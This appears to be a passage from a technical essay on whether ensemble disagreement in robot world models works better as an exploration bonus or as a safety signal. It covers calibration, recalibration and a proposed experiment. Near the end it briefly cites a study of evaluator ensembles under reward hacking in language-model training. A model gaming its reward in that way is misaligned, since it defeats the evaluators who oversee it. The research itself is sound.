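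Measuring disagreement about reward instead would ignore the curtain, but could miss other errors. Vakalis compared five sizes of the TD-MPC2 model on the same cheetah task. The models' reward-prediction errors were all small, between 0.03 and 0.09, but their returns fell as their errors about the cheetah's movement grew. The largest model had almost the best reward predictions, but the worst movement predictions and a very poor return. This is a correlation among five related models on one task, so it may not hold elsewhere.

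More accurate predictions don't guarantee safer plans. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) reports a navigation task in which an agent that planned with an ensemble collided in 36% to 40% of episodes. An agent that planned with another type of model collided in 16% of episodes in one run and 18% in another, even though that model made larger prediction errors over ten steps. These figures compare whole models, so they don't show whether the ensemble's disagreement rose before the collisions.

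### The calibration condition

The safety guarantees for methods such as SOOPER assume that the ensemble never underestimates its error by more than a known factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following has to hold for every state, every action and every episode at once:

|true expected next state − mean prediction| ≤ β × disagreement

The condition applies to each dimension of the state separately. Overestimating disagreement doesn't violate it, so designers could in principle satisfy it by making β very large, but the robot would then leave almost everything to its fallback policy. The condition is violated if the members agree and are wrong on even one unfamiliar staircase.

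Calibration in the ordinary sense is a much weaker property. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, call a model calibrated if, for example, its 90% intervals contain the outcome about 90% of the time. Suppose the robot makes nine trips in ten through corridors, where its 90% intervals always contain the outcome, and one in ten to the basement, where they never do. The intervals then meet this standard even though they are useless in the basement.

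Calibrated intervals can also be uninformative. A model that gives the same wide interval for every input may be perfectly calibrated, so Kuleshov and colleagues also want intervals to be as narrow as possible. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) assigned a model's predictions random uncertainties, unrelated to the real uncertainty, and the method of Kuleshov and colleagues made these almost perfectly calibrated.

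Exploration and caution also require different kinds of accuracy from the ensemble. If disagreement is an agent's only reward, multiplying every disagreement value by ten doesn't change which policy is best, so only the relative sizes have to be right. If disagreement is used as a safety cost, its absolute size has to be right, because the agent compares it with a budget. For a handover rule, disagreement only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

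### Recalibration on held-out data

Designers can correct an ensemble's intervals after training. The method of Kuleshov and colleagues works like this:

1. Set aside some data that the ensemble did not train on.
2. For each held-out example, find the probability that the ensemble assigned to values no higher than the actual outcome.
3. For each probability level p, count how often this number was at most p.
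4. Fit an increasing function R that maps each stated level to the observed frequency.
5. Pass the probabilities in new forecasts through R.

If the ensemble predicts that outcomes will fall below some value 95% of the time, but only 80 of 100 held-out outcomes do, R relabels the 95% level as 80%. The robot must then use a higher value to get a true 95% limit. Recalibration lowered the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on each of eight standard datasets. The largest error fell from 0.205 to 0.017.

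The guarantee requires enough held-out data and new inputs from the same distribution. An exploring robot breaks the second requirement by design, because its bonus leads it to places unlike those in its data. A cautious robot can break it too, even if it never leaves the corridors, because its planner picks plans with low disagreement, and those plans aren't a random sample of trips.

The correction is also the same for every input. If the intervals need to be twice as wide in the corridors and ten times as wide in the basement, a correction from corridor data doubles both, and the robot's designers can't tell from it that the basement is different. Once the robot has explored the basement, they can hold out some of the new data and recalibrate, but the correction still won't reflect places the robot has yet to see.

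### Better at novelty, worse at error

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, study why exploration based on uncertainty about value works well in some environments and badly in others. They found practical problems in representing the uncertainty, propagating it from later steps to earlier ones, and optimising a policy for it.

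On an artificial task with three clusters of training examples, the members of an ordinary ensemble agreed in the gaps between the clusters, although their predictions there were inaccurate. Diaz-Bone and colleagues propose an alternative that starts from a set of fixed random functions. A network called the corrector learns to cancel these functions at the training inputs. Away from the data the cancellation fails, and the remainder is the measure of uncertainty. They build the functions from cosines, with a length scale that controls how far from the data the uncertainty reappears.

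They compared the methods on eight standard datasets. In each, they sorted the examples by one input and hid the middle third. The detection score is the probability that a badly predicted hidden example gets higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Method | Detection score | Correlation of uncertainty with error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Random functions from standard networks | 0.749 | 0.177 |
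| Cosine functions, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Cosine functions, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The cosine functions were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which matters most for a bonus. The ensemble was better at predicting the size of errors, which matters more for a penalty, though its correlation of 0.304 is weak. One probable reason is that the corrector doesn't use the outcomes, so its uncertainty depends only on where the data lie. Ensemble members are trained on the outcomes, so they may also disagree where the outcomes are hard to predict. On an artificial task, however, the cosine functions had the higher correlation as well.

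Propagation caused a different problem. An agent usually trains its value estimate for one state towards the reward plus its estimate for the next state. If both estimates contain a fixed random function, the difference between the function's values in the two states acts like noise in the reward. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore learn the reward and the uncertainty with separate networks. This made the uncertainty a better guide to errors in the value estimates on the simulated pole and cart, and also on the cheetah except with the shortest length scales. The value estimates could still be far off in rarely visited states.

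The final algorithm, DEVOTE, also ignores the sign of the remainder at each step. If the remainders at two successive steps are +1 and −1, they cancel when added, but their sizes add up to 2. Adding the sizes gives a stronger signal for exploration, but the total no longer represents the spread of plausible values. A change that improves the bonus can therefore make the same quantity a worse measure of risk.

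The optimisation problem arises because the bonus keeps changing as the agent learns, and networks can gradually lose the ability to adapt. In a U-shaped maze, an agent stayed in the part it had explored, although the other arm was still new. It reached the other arm when Diaz-Bone and colleagues periodically moved the weights of its exploration networks partway back to random values. So even with a bonus, new data corrects overestimated disagreement only if the networks can still learn from it.

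In five environments, DEVOTE matched or beat the other exploration methods, including an adapted version of SOMBRL. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose the length scale for each environment according to how well the agent explored, and they did not test whether the uncertainty works as a penalty.

### The right order and the wrong size

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined RWM-U, a world model for a four-legged robot. To encourage caution, its designers subtract the disagreement among its five ensemble members from the reward. Over predictions of up to 100 steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, so it ranked predictions well by how wrong they were. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the mean prediction, compared with 68% for a calibrated bell curve.

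To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 for predictions one step ahead, by 31 for up to 100 steps and by 42 for up to 368. A suitable λ can make up for a constant factor, but not for one that grows with the length of the prediction. This matters if designers use disagreement to judge how far a long plan has drifted from reality.

The design of the ensemble explains part of the shortfall. The five members are small networks attached to one shared model, so about 89% of each member's parameters are identical to every other member's. Their disagreement can't reflect uncertainty about anything the shared model leaves out. The five small networks in Plan2Explore also take one shared internal state as input, so they may have the same weakness. RWM-U's released code also feeds the average prediction back to all members after every step, which keeps their errors from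 building up separately. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Fully separate networks did better than shared ones but still underestimated their errors.

Singh then tried recalibrating with a separate multiplier for each prediction length, fitting the multipliers on nine recorded episodes and testing them on the tenth. The share of errors within one standard deviation came close to the target. The share within two standard deviations was 84% at 100 steps instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution.

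The multipliers worked less well when models were tested on episodes they had not trained on. Average coverage at 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly on target, but only 72 of 180 individual tests came close enough to the target. The data came from one robot with one gait. Singh trained no policy, so the effect of the miscalibration on the robot's behaviour is unknown.

### Near the data and far from it

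Disagreement can also rank predictions incorrectly by error. Vakalis trained five copies of a model called PreJEPA and measured the rank correlation between their disagreement and their prediction errors. It was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when the actions were random, so disagreement was almost useless for identifying the worse predictions. A robot may most need the warning in an unfamiliar place, where disagreement may be uninformative.

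Other models did better in tests that mixed familiar and unfamiliar situations, with correlations of 0.776 for TD-MPC2 and 0.417 for LeWM. When Vakalis combined disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data, the ranking got slightly worse for both. Distance alone did much worse, with correlations of 0.521 and 0.140.

This fits an older finding in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that uncertainty estimates followed errors in the dynamics more closely than they followed distance from the data. An ensemble may therefore predict error better than a pure measure of novelty does, while the results of Diaz-Bone and colleagues suggest that a measure of novelty can guide exploration better. If so, designers who need both a caution signal and an exploration bonus may do better with two estimators than with one.

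### An experiment that would settle the matter

No published study appears to score the same ensemble both as a guide to exploration and as a predictor of failure. Zanger and colleagues came close with a single network that estimates the variance an ensemble would have. It detected unfamiliar images better than an ensemble of 15 networks, and as an exploration bonus it was the only method tested that found the goal in every run of three maze tasks. But these were separate tests, and neither measured whether the estimate predicts failure. Nabail and colleagues reversed the sign of the disagreement term in UBP2, but they counted only successes and changed the planner at the same time.

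A suitable experiment needs a simulated building in which some mistakes are permanent for the agent, while researchers can restore any state and run any plan to see what would happen. It could proceed as follows:

1. Train agents that are identical except that λ is positive, zero or negative, and give each the same number of steps.
2. At regular intervals, freeze a copy of each ensemble. Let its disagreement choose where to collect the next batch of data, and measure how much the retrained models improve compared with a random batch of the same size.
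3. Use the same frozen ensemble to plan, once with a bonus and once with a penalty. Run the plans and record whether disagreement predicted which ones failed and how far the predicted returns were off.
4. Test each ensemble on plans that the other agents' ensembles selected.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) contains useful controls for such a test. It describes a protocol for language models that uses disagreement among automated judges to select prompts for further training. In later rounds the current model writes the answers, so the protocol tests the selection rule on answers that the rule has helped to change. One control group gets the same amount of training without focusing on disagreement. Another matches the judges' initial scores but ignores their spread, which separates the effect of disagreement from the effect of choosing hard examples. The robot experiment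 could similarly include an agent that visits places with the same predicted rewards as those the exploring agent visits, but chooses among them without regard to disagreement.

Researchers should report separately, for familiar and unfamiliar places, whether disagreement ranks plans correctly and whether its size is right. If an ensemble guides exploration well but misses failures, designers need a different signal for caution. If the exploring agent's ensemble predicts failures better than the cautious agent's, the extra data from unfamiliar places probably matter more than the errors that optimisation selects.

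The last step of the experiment would help explain any missed failures. If the ensemble is accurate on other agents' plans but not on plans chosen using it, selection is causing the errors, and a second, independently trained ensemble could check the chosen plans. If the first ensemble is inaccurate on both, the second may well have the same blind spots, and the agent needs new data or a person's help.

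To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of low-disagreement plans fail, researchers would have to run about 300 of them without a failure. This is practical in a simulator but hardly on a real staircase, so they would still need to check whether the simulator result holds for physical robots.
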